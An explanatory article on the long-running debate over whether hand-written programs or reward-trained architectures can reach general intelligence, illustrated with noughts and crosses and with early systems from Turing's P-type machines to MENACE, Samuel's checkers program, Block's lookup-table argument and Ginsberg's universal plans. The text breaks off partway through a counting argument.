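# Hand-written programs and reward-trained architectures as designs for general intelligence

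## The two designs and the argument between them

People can design a machine to act intelligently in two broad ways. They can write a hard-coded program, which spells out the behaviour as instructions for the machine to follow. Or they can build a reward-trained architecture, which has adjustable settings and leaves most of the behaviour open. As this machine acts, it receives a reward signal, a number that measures how well it is doing, and a learning rule changes the settings so that the number tends to rise.

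According to an old argument in artificial intelligence, the two designs differ fundamentally. The trained machine is supposed to be less like a program than like a huge table that maps sensory conditions to actions, and only it can reach general intelligence. Versions of this dispute have continued since the 1940s. Much of the disagreement arises because the parties use words such as "program" and "table" in different senses. A children's game is a sufficient example for defining most of these words.

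### Two players of noughts and crosses

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in American English), two players take turns marking X or O on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three of their marks in a line wins. If neither makes a mistake, the game ends in a draw.

*Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy* (Rapaport, 2002) gives a complete hard-coded program for playing X, taken from an encyclopedia article by Albert Zobrist. The program has six rules in a fixed order and uses the first one that applies. If X has two marks in a line, it completes the line. Otherwise, if O has two in a line, it blocks that line. Otherwise, if two lines that each hold one X and no O cross at an empty square, it plays there, creating two threats at once. If O has such a square, it takes that square. Otherwise it plays a vacant corner, or any empty square if no corner is free. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 program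 used a similar list of eight rules, with the centre ahead of the corners.

In a game with the squares numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, the machine is playing X and has to move. X holds 1 and 9, and O holds 2 and 5. X has two marks on a diagonal, but O holds the square between them, so the winning rule does not apply. O has two marks in the middle column and square 8 is empty, so the blocking rule puts an X on 8. Anyone can see from the rules why the machine made this move. The same blocking rule covers every other position in which O threatens to finish a line, without anyone having to list those positions.

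A reward-trained player can do without any of these instructions. In its simplest form it is a list of positions, and for each position the list holds one number per empty square, all of them 0 at the start. The machine usually plays the square with the highest number. Now and then it plays a random one, because a player that sticks to familiar moves never finds a better one. At the end of the game the reward signal is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the learning rule shifts the number behind every move that the machine made a little way towards that reward:

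Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the position, a is the square the machine chose, Q(s, a) is the number in the list, r is the reward, and α is a small step size, say 0.1.

In the position above, X has five empty squares to choose from. Suppose the opponent wins whenever it can. If X plays 3, O completes the middle column, and the number for square 3 drops from 0 to −0.1. After a second such loss, it drops to −0.19. The numbers for squares 4, 6 and 7 fall in the same way. Square 8 leads to a draw if X plays the rest of the game properly. Early in training, mistakes later in the game may lower its number for a while, but draws bring it back towards 0. Eventually square 8 has the highest number, so the machine plays it and blocks the column, although nobody told it to block and no entry in the list represents a line or a threat. Some of the first machines trained by reward worked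 much like this, including a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes.

The list is simple, but it treats every position separately. If the position is flipped along its diagonal, O holds 4 and 5 and the right move is 6. The rule player treats this as the same case. The list has a separate entry for it whose five numbers are still 0, so the machine will keep losing there until enough losses have changed them. The list can have at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares has three possible contents, and many of these arrangements cannot occur in play. A programmer can reduce the whole game to 765 positions by counting rotations and reflections as one, but that means putting knowledge about the game in by hand.

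Training does let a player adapt to its opponent, whereas the rule player treats every opponent alike. If an opponent habitually overlooks one kind of threat, training gradually shifts the numbers towards the moves that exploit that weakness.

### The vocabulary

A policy maps what an agent has sensed to what it does. It is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all possible sequences of sensory inputs and A is the set of available actions. In noughts and crosses, the current board contains everything that matters, so the policy can map the board directly to a move. A policy is abstract and separate from the machinery that produces it, so two machines that make the same move on every board have the same policy, even if they compute their moves differently.

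A lookup table is a policy written as a list, with one entry for each situation. A parameter is an adjustable number inside a system. In the trained player above, every number in the list is a parameter. In a neural network, which is a web of simple computing units, the parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between units.

General intelligence here means competence across tasks that the designer did not foresee. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from both. He counts built-in knowledge and experience because an unlimited supply of either can produce high skill with little or no generalisation, the ability to act well in situations that did not occur in training. Venkatasubramanian and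 Kar (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, criticise benchmarks on the same grounds, since a developer with enough data and computing power can force a high score on a test that ignores how efficiently the system acquired its skill. Their "g-index" scores that efficiency on a set of real-world tasks and takes into account how much each task differs from the system's earlier experience.

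Both noughts-and-crosses players fail by this standard. The rule player's skill comes from what its author knew about the game, and the list's from a very large number of games. Both can become almost unbeatable, but neither can do anything else. Chollet's definition therefore does not automatically favour training, because a reward-trained machine that has practised every task it can do may be as narrow as one whose author wrote out every task by hand.

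### Three questions

The argument for reward training treats three separate questions as one: whether an author or training determines the behaviour, whether the behaviour exists inside the machine as stored entries or as a computation, and which design can become general.

Whether a person or a reward signal produced a program does not determine whether the program calculates its moves or looks them up. Zobrist's rules calculate a move, but a programmer could run them on every possible board and store the results in a lookup table. Reward can adjust the parameters of a neural network, which calculates its move from the board and stores no entry for any particular position. Someone who found a lookup table inside a machine could not tell from the table alone whether a person or a reward signal had filled it in.

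The form of the behaviour is also easy to misjudge from outside, because any policy over a finite number of situations, including the rule player's, could in principle be written as a table. Every machine that acts, even a thermostat, maps sensory conditions to actions, so this description cannot distinguish trained machines from programs. The comparison with a table therefore has force only if it is a claim about what is inside the machine.

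One attraction of training is that it can adapt to a small change in the game. In misère noughts and crosses, three in a line loses. The rule player keeps completing its line at the first opportunity until somebody rewrites it. The trained list starts out just as badly, but its losses bring rewards of −1, and the same learning rule gradually reverses the numbers, even if its author has never heard of misère. On a four-by-four board, though, the list has no entries and training starts from nothing. Any generality therefore belongs to the learning rule, not to the policy it produced. People on both sides of the dispute have used "general" for two different achievements: a learner that can master many tasks one after another, and a policy that copes with an unfamiliar task at once.

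### The argument

In its strongest form the case for reward training has four premises.

1. General intelligence requires competent behaviour in more situations, and more varied ones, than any group of people can foresee, let alone write instructions for. Authors can write only small parts of such behaviour.
2. A learning rule that follows a reward signal does not need this foresight. It can set millions of interacting parameters to values that produce behaviour which nobody could have written and which nobody has to understand.
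3. What training leaves in the machine is a mapping from sensory conditions to actions, closer to a vast lookup table than to any procedure that an engineer would compose. The trained machine is therefore a different kind of thing from a program, and better programming does not lead to it.
4. The human brain, the one undisputed example of general intelligence, is a machine of this kind: a general learner whose behaviour reward has shaped.

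Conclusion: only a reward-trained architecture can reach general intelligence.

Curt Welch, in the online discussion *What do you think?*, argued for most of these steps. The claim about the limits of authors rules out hand-written intelligence, while the claims about learning rules and the brain are meant to show that there is another way to build intelligence and that this way works. The comparison with a lookup table supports the idea of a difference in kind, but the conclusion does not depend on it, so proving that trained machines are nothing like tables would not refute the case for training. The weak point is the word "only", which assumes that authors must write behaviour, when they can also write a method for working it out. A short program that plays through every continuation of a noughts-and-crosses game before it moves contains no advice about forks or corners, and its author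 can adapt it to misère by changing the line that determines who has won. The word "only" also assumes that nobody will combine written parts with trained ones.

Critics have attacked all four premises. *Artificial Addition* disputes both the limits of authors and the table picture. The essay is a parable about people who do not understand arithmetic and hope to get it from more stored entries, from evolution or from bigger computers, when they lack a grasp of addition in general. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes the reach of learning rules, objecting that engineers must carefully customise machine learning to each new problem.

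People criticized the lookup table well before neural networks became the usual example of a trained machine. In the mailing-list post *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, CurtAdams (1997) points out that with any real table it is easy to construct a sentence that the table does not contain, at which point the conversation breaks down. The post quotes Michael Lorrey's proposed repair, which was to use several tables, for definitions, synonyms, slang and so on, together with grammatical logic and a translator between English and mathematics. Such a system relies heavily on computation, which makes it something like a program again. Another post in the thread quotes a participant named Hal, who regarded the table as a conduit to whatever person or program had created it, and located the mind in that creator.

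The premise about the brain conflicts with a rival theory called evolved modularity. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents this theory through a quotation from evolutionary psychology, which describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". On this view, each program handles its own problem, such as recognising faces, foraging, choosing a mate or watching for predators, and any learning takes place inside particular modules. If the theory is right, the best example of general intelligence owes much of its ability to something closer to a hard-coded program, produced by evolution rather than a programmer.

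### Hand-written parts of trained systems

Brooks's complaint applies even to noughts and crosses. Before training began, a person decided to represent a position as a pattern of nine squares, give the list one number per empty square, start the numbers at 0 and move them by a tenth of the difference. The same person chose the opponent and how often the player would try a random square. These choices make up the architecture, the learning rule and the conditions of training, and the player learned none of them from reward.

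The person also chose the rewards, which strongly affect the machine's behaviour. Suppose a draw scored −1, the same as a loss. In the position where X should block on square 8, blocking leads at best to a draw if O plays well, so it gets no more reward than letting O win. Against an opponent who sometimes overlooks a winning move, the machine may learn to ignore the threat and try to complete its own line. Changing one reward could therefore remove the blocking move that training seemed to have discovered by itself. In some systems a second trained model supplies the reward, but people still decide how to train that model.

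Hard-coded programs can also be partly trained. A programmer who changes a number in a chess program, replays a few hundred games and keeps the change if the program wins more of them is carrying out a slow learning rule by hand. Real systems lie between the two extremes and differ in how much of their behaviour an author wrote and how much came from training. Anyone who claims that a system succeeded because of its training therefore has to say which parts the training supplied.

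## 1948–1968: the first machines trained by reward

### Turing's pleasure and pain machines

In 1948, when hardly any computers existed, Alan Turing proposed training machines by reward. His report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, takes the human brain as a guide and suggests that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", which has little useful structure until somebody educates it. Some of Turing's unorganised machines were networks of two-state units, connected at random and synchronised by a central clock. Others, the P-types, had two inputs for a teacher, one for pleasure and one for pain.

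A P-type machine runs on a table that gives its next step for each internal condition, but most entries start out blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it makes a random provisional entry and acts on it. A pain signal cancels every provisional entry, even if only one was bad, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. Turing trained one such machine on paper until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory. Given enough memory, a machine organised like that can run any program. So in one of the earliest designs of this kind, training by reward produced a programmable computer, which counts against the idea that trained machines and programs are different kinds of thing.

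In a 1950 paper, Turing accepted something close to the old argument's first premise. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, even for traffic lights, since a fault might show red and green together. But he denied that this counts against machines. He argued that a human body obeys laws of nature that nobody could restate as rules of conduct, and that a machine can follow fixed laws in the same way.

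Turing argued for training because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He guessed that a machine would need 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass as a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working at his rate could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

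Turing proposed building a child machine so that punishment would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and reward would make them more likely. He taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also explained that a machine with fixed rules can learn if those rules revise a set of lesser, temporary ones. On this account, a learning machine is itself a hand-written program that training can partly rewrite.

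Turing expected reward and punishment to be only part of a machine's education. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A signal with two possible values carries at most one binary digit, so a teacher who gave one every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to convey 10⁹ digits. Turing gave the example of a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels for giving the machine orders in a symbolic language, and he considered building in a complete system of logical inference. His limit applies only to information from the teacher. A machine can also learn by observing the world, and one that plays games against itself can collect rewards much faster than any person could give them.

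### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The best-known programs of the 1950s did not use reward. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, described in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), searched for proofs in elementary logic. It kept a list of axioms and previously proved theorems, and usually worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, for example, it could look for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. If one method failed, it tried another. Such methods are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success.

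Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. The best exhaustive method the three researchers had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

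The program also benefited from experience, because it kept every theorem it proved for use in later proofs. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in one step, in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed. With the axioms and one earlier theorem, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. The program used no reward signal, and its methods stayed the same.

From this result, Newell and colleagues claimed that simple processes, suitably organised, are sufficient for solving problems. They also offered the program as a theory of human thinking, although they conceded that they had not fitted it to human data and could so far compare it with people only qualitatively. The proofs support the objection that programmers can write a method instead of the behaviour itself, at least in a subject such as logic, where people can state the rules exactly. Newell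 and colleagues could not even predict the program's behaviour in detail without working through its steps by hand.

The same three men then tried to separate the method from the subject. Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, set out at the end of that year, works by means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present object with the goal and pick out a difference between them.
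2. Look up, in a table that the programmer has supplied, which operations tend to reduce that kind of difference, and choose one.
3. If the operation fits the present object, apply it and start again from the result. If it does not fit, make it a subgoal to change the object until it does, and pursue that subgoal by the same method.
4. If a subgoal looks no easier than the goal it is meant to serve, abandon it and try another operation.

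*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the later steps of a standard example, in which GPS must turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first finds that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and", which gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". The left half still contains "implies" where the goal has "or". The first rule GPS tries does not fit an "implies" statement, and GPS drops it because making it fit looks no easier than the original problem. Another rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then gives the goal, "(Q or P) and R".

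The word "general" in the name referred to this loop, which contains nothing specific to logic. The authors claimed that it would work on any task that someone could describe as objects, operations and differences, and that people solve problems in much the same way. In another 1958 article, Simon and Newell predicted that, within a visible future, machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. George Ernst and Newell later ran GPS on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and symbolic integration. But for every new task a person had to write out the objects, the operations and the table that linked differences to operations, which was often much of the intellectual work. Newell and Simon took up learning within GPS in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), but in the program as people used it, a person still supplied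 this knowledge.

### MENACE, a table made of matchboxes

*A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) credits the best-known early machine trained by reward to Donald Michie, then a biologist at the University of Edinburgh. Michie had no computer, so he built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

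MENACE always moves first and plays O. It has one box for each position it can face, and rotations and reflections of a position share a box. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counted 287 boxes, while the University of Göttingen's *MENACE* gives about 304. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, tilts it forward and plays the move matching the first bead to reach the front. An untrained box holds four beads of each colour for MENACE's first move, three for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. There are no boxes for the fifth move because only one square is left, as Chalkdust's *Menace* explains.

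Suppose an untrained MENACE plays a game, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 as before. The box for the empty board holds twelve beads, four each for a corner, a side and the centre. A corner bead comes out, so O goes on 1, and the opponent puts X on 9. This position is symmetrical about the diagonal through 1 and 9, so the seven empty squares give only four different moves, and its box holds three beads for each. A bead for 3 comes out. O now threatens to complete the top row, and X blocks on 2. The third box holds two beads for each of the five empty squares, and a bead for 7 comes out. O can now win on either 4 or 5, and X can block only one of them. X takes 5, which also gives X two marks in the middle column.

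The fourth box contains three beads, one each for squares 4, 6 and 8. Square 4 wins at once. Square 8 blocks the middle column, and the game is a draw if X then takes 4. Square 6 does neither, so X wins by taking 8. After a win, the operator adds three beads of the chosen colour to each box used. After a draw, the operator adds one, and after a loss, removes the chosen bead from each box. For each box, the table gives the number of beads for the chosen move, the total number of beads, and the probability of choosing that move again.

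| Position | Move | Before | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | Corner | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Second move | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Third move | 7 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Fourth move | 4 to win, 8 to draw, 6 to lose | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

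Against an opponent who repeats the same replies, a single win raises the chance of the whole winning sequence from 1 in 180 to about 1 in 21. The penalty for the loss is less fair. Square 7 was an excellent third move that guaranteed a win with correct play, but its probability falls from 20% to 11% because of a blunder one move later. Michie expected late moves to matter more to the result, so he chose starting numbers that make their probabilities change more after each game. One loss removes the blunder from the fourth box altogether but only slightly lowers the probability of the corner opening. If losses empty a box, MENACE resigns when that position comes up.

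Michie played the first tournament against MENACE himself, 220 games over 16 hours. After about 20 games, MENACE was drawing consistently. He then tried more unusual lines of play and won for a while, until MENACE stopped losing to those as well.

A program on a Pegasus 2 computer later simulated the matchboxes at about a game a second. Random play favoured the opening side by about two to one. Against a random opponent, the simulated learner improved but did not become infallible in either of two runs. Michie thought the reinforcements were probably so strong that it settled on moves too early and never fully unlearned them. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. Learning against random play is much harder than learning against an expert, because an expert's habits limit the game to a small share of the possible positions.

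Michie also noticed that a fixed reward for a draw makes little sense. A draw is good news for a player who usually loses and bad news for one who usually wins. In his revised program each result multiplies the odds of choosing a move again by

M^(v − μ)

where v is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, μ is a weighted average of recent results, and M is a number above 1 that is larger for moves near the end of the game. With M = 2 and an average of −0.8, a draw multiplies the odds by about 1.74. With an average of 0.8, it multiplies them by about 0.57.

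MENACE is a physical lookup table. Anyone can open a box and count the beads to see what the machine is likely to do in that position. Its builder supplied the symmetries and the starting beads, and its operator has to recognise each position and find the right box. Gardner saw every reason to expect that a chess machine would someday reach a master's skill after thousands of games with experts. Michie, however, limited his method to problems with few enough choice-points to list one by one.

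### BOXES and the cost of cutting up the world

A board game has distinct positions, but the readings of a physical sensor vary continuously. Michie and R. A. Chambers addressed this problem in 1968 with BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole. In their simulation, the pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a short track. The program can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run ends when the pole leans too far or the cart reaches the end of the track.

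Four readings describe the state of this system: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Michie and Chambers cut the position and the angle into five ranges each and the two speeds into three ranges each, which gives 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 boxes. Each box holds one current decision, left or right, along with a record of how long runs lasted after each choice. At the end of a run the program updates the record in every box that it visited and calculates a value for each direction d:

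value(d) = (L + K·T) / (U + K)

L is the total time that the pole stayed up after pushes in direction d from that box, and U is the number of those pushes, with older runs counting for less. T is a target time based on the program's recent performance, and K is a constant. The program sets the box to the direction with the higher value. Suppose T is 100 time steps and K is 10. If the pole stayed up for an average of 80 steps after 20 pushes to the left, left has a value of (1,600 + 1,000)/30, or about 87. An untried push to the right has a value of 100, so the program tries it next. The target therefore helps the program explore, as drawing beads at random does in MENACE.

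Dividing the states into boxes makes the problem small enough for a table, but it discards the differences between states in the same box. Suppose one box covers every pole leaning between 1 and 6 degrees to the right with an angular speed of less than 50 degrees a second in either direction. If the pole is at 5 degrees and still falling to the right, the cart needs a push to the right to bring it back underneath the pole. If the pole is at 2 degrees and already swinging back at 40 degrees a second, the cart needs a push to the left, or the pole will overshoot. The program must treat both states alike, and its record for the box averages over cases that need opposite actions. More training cannot fix this, because the table has no separate entries for the two states.

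Narrower ranges would reduce the error, but halving all of them multiplies the number of boxes by 2⁴, from 225 to 3,600, so the program has on average a sixteenth as much experience of each box. This problem gets rapidly worse with more sensors. A pole at 5.9 degrees and one at 6.1 degrees are also in almost the same physical situation, but if a boundary falls at 6 degrees, the program has to learn what to do in each case separately. The boundaries are themselves hand-written knowledge about poles and carts, and the reward signal cannot change them.

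### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program at IBM, which he first ran with learning in 1955, avoided some of these limits by combining hand-written search with learned numbers. Samuel described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The search procedure, which he wrote by hand, looks at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty when pieces are being exchanged. It scores the boards at the ends of these lines of play and works backwards, assuming that the program will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest.

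Samuel first tested a form of learning in which the program stored each board position it met, along with the score its search had computed. If a later three-move search ended on a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Once the store had grown to about 53,000 positions, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it significantly would take at least twenty times as many positions.

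His second method shared what it learned across positions. The program scored any board b with a weighted sum,

score(b) = w₁f₁(b) + w₂f₂(b) + … + w₁₆f₁₆(b)

plus a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. Each f measures a feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is a learned weight. A change in one weight affects the score of every board with that feature, including boards that the program has never met. This is function approximation, the calculation of many values from a smaller set of shared parameters.

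To adjust the weights, the program compared its earlier score for a board with the score it got one turn later by looking ahead. If the earlier score was 2 and the later one was 6, the first estimate had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour should get more weight. The program kept a running correlation between each feature and these errors and used the correlations to set the weights. It used sixteen features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that seemed unimportant. In self-play, a changing version, Alpha, played a fixed version, Beta. Beta took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won, and after three bad results for Alpha, the program changed Alpha's scoring drastically. The program learned mostly from differences between its own estimates, with the results of games as a coarser check.

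Without the fixed term for pieces, the program could have made its estimates agree perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The term's sign also defined the task, since reversing it would have made the program get better at losing its pieces. Samuel had also written the list of features, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

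Samuel reported that a checkers program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of machine play. The two kinds of learning he tried, storing positions and adjusting shared weights, had nearly opposite strengths. Stored positions helped most where a specialised technique was necessary or where the results of a move came much later, while shared weights helped most where there were too many different positions to store. The version with shared weights soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win a certain ending with two kings against one.

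Samuel contrasted his program with a randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment. He expected the network approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but judged that practical ones were a long way off. His own approach was much more efficient and worked on existing computers, although it needed new programming for each application.

In his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel returned to tables in a different form. He sorted the features into small groups, allowed each feature only a few values, and gave every combination of values within a group its own entry. These "signature tables" could capture interactions between features, which a weighted sum mostly misses. Unlike the store of 53,000 boards, they also applied to positions the program had never seen. The program filled them in from records of expert games.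 Samuel considered the new method much better than the weighted sum, although the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

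## 1956–1996: could a lookup table act intelligently?

Both philosophers and engineers studied machines that act by looking up what to do in a table. Philosophers asked whether such a machine would be intelligent, even if nobody could build one, while engineers, who had robots to control, asked how big the table would have to be.

### A machine with a reply for everything

Turing's test for a thinking machine depends only on behaviour. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to work out which is the computer. The computer may use any trick, such as taking a long time over a multiplication and then getting it slightly wrong.

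In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who had recently coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that someone could in principle design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. Given the current input and the past history, the machine "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". With a suitable dictionary it would pass Turing's test, but few people would say that it was thinking.

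The dictionary needs an entry for every possible conversation so far, because the right reply can depend on something said much earlier. Suppose the interrogator mentions that her name is Ruth and twenty minutes later asks the machine what her name is. With only one entry per question, the machine could not answer. With an entry for this whole conversation, including "Ruth" near the beginning, it can find the reply "Ruth" and appear to remember her name, although it has only looked up the entry.

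In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a machine of this kind to argue against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is a matter of how a system behaves or could behave. Block first strengthened the view. Turing had relied on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's short program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so that a remark containing "father" brought a stock question about fathers, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judge and let behaviourists assume that they could define a "sensible" reply. Intelligence in conversation then became the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might say. He preferred "capacity"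 to "disposition" because a person who is paralysed, or who has a reason to look stupid, is still intelligent.

The usual objections to behaviourism do not refute this definition. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence.

Block answered with a machine whose programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, whatever the other side types. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, but Block thought that it was no more intelligent than a toaster and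 that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

Block concluded that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they did and would do, while only one of them was intelligent, because they processed information differently. He called this doctrine psychologism. It allows a machine to be intelligent without thinking as people do. Block imagined Martians who write for human journals but whose minds work by different mechanisms, and he said it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He objected to one specific mechanism, finding a line in a list and repeating it.

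### Size, arithmetic and the origin of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns could go in 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Jack Copeland used this point to defend Turing in his introduction to Turing's paper. He argued that Block's example shows only that an unthinking machine could pass the test in a possible world where a computer can store an astronomically large table and search it in a reasonable time. Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, because he was offering a criterion for thinking and not a definition.

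Copeland found a hint of this reply in a 1952 discussion. The mathematician Max Newman remarked that writing a routine to analyse chess completely would take only an hour or two, but running it would take billions of years. Turing answered that he thought this question of time would involve all the real technical difficulty.

Block had anticipated the objection from size, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since a definition of intelligence must hold in every possible case. Block and Copeland can both be right. If Block is correct that the machine is not intelligent, then intelligence is more than a capacity for certain behaviour. But because the universe is too small to hold the table, a long and sensible conversation is still excellent evidence of intelligence.

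The computer scientist Hector Levesque's 2009 paper *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* uses addition to show how large a lookup table would have to be. A book listing every possible sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because the numbers have 200 digits between them. The school method needs only a table of the hundred sums of two single digits, a rule for carrying, and about two hundred small steps. Someone who did not know how to add could follow a short book of instructions for this method, but would know how to add after memorising it. No book that could physically exist would let someone get all the sums right without containing a method of addition. Levesque used the example to argue against the assumption that a trick involving no understanding could produce the right behaviour on a large scale. The argument works well for addition, because people know the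 short method and can see that it is real addition, but it does not prove that every compact program for conversation would understand what it was saying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, asked in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) where such a table would come from. He was writing about consciousness, but the question applies equally to intelligence. A table filled at random would be almost all nonsense, so if every reply is sensible, something must have worked the replies out, perhaps by simulating a person in each conversation. The thinking therefore lies with whoever or whatever made the table, as Hal had argued in the mailing-list thread and Block also held. The table's origin explains why the replies are good, but it doesn't make looking them up any more intelligent.

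Block's conclusion is a problem for the old argument, which likens trained machines to lookup tables. If he is right, a machine that really was a table would not be intelligent, however well it behaved. A supporter of the argument can either reject his conclusion and hold that only behaviour matters, or drop the comparison.

Reward could not fill such a table anyway. In a plain lookup table, a reward changes only the entries the machine has used, as in Michie's matchboxes. A machine holding a billion conversations a second since the universe began would have held about 4 × 10²⁶, a negligible fraction of 10⁹⁰. To learn to converse by reward, a machine would have to apply what it learned in one conversation to others it had never had.

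### Universal plans

The engineers' dispute began with a practical problem in robotics. A classical planning program takes a starting situation and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. If something unexpected happens while the robot is carrying out the sequence, the remaining actions may be useless.

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a different kind of plan, which specifies a goal but no starting point and gives a reaction for every situation the robot might meet. He illustrated it in the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot stacks labelled blocks, and added a baby who wandered about knocking them over. A universal plan for putting block A on block B might look like this:

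1. If A is on B, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, if there is anything on A, move the top block of that pile to the table.
3. Otherwise, if there is anything on B, move the top block of that pile to the table.
4. Otherwise, put A on B.

After each action, the robot looks at the blocks again and starts from the top of the list. If the baby puts block C on A, the robot follows the second rule and removes it, without needing a new plan.

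Marcel Schoppers used a planning program to construct his plans automatically from a description of what each action does, rather than writing them by hand or training them by reward. In his thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), he explained that the robot can usually find something to do by searching this description, even before the planning starts. But its choice might come too late or be seriously wrong, so the planner adds rules that help the robot avoid such mistakes.

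In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to basic actions, such as moving a block. He did not count "think about what to do next" as a basic action. He objected that a robot could not store the whole function if its world was at all complicated.

Ginsberg accepted that an approximate plan, which is sometimes wrong, would do for walking or playing a video game, where speed matters most. He thought it unsuitable for tasks where an agent should be able to do better by thinking longer. Nils Nilsson had suggested that a stored plan could include an instruction to call a planner. Ginsberg replied that this left the hard part to the planner and turned the stored plan into a way of compressing answers the robot already had.

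### The counting argument

Ginsberg supported his objection with mathematics. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each of which gives a yes or a no, and suppose that every combination of readings can occur. A table of what to do then has 2ⁿ rows. If there are two actions, each row can have either of two entries, so there are

2^(2ⁿ)

possible tables. Three sensors already give 8 rows and 256 tables.

The robot does not have to store its table row by row, because a circuit might calculate the entries. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes two yes/no signals and produces one. A gate has to give an output for each of four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. To describe a circuit with g gates, someone has to specify the type of each gate and say which of the g + n available signals, from gates and sensors, goes into each of its two inputs. One more choice determines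 which signal controls the action. The number of circuits with g gates is therefore at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + 1)

Each circuit produces only one table. To cover all the tables, there must be at least as many circuits as tables, and taking logarithms to base 2 turns this condition into

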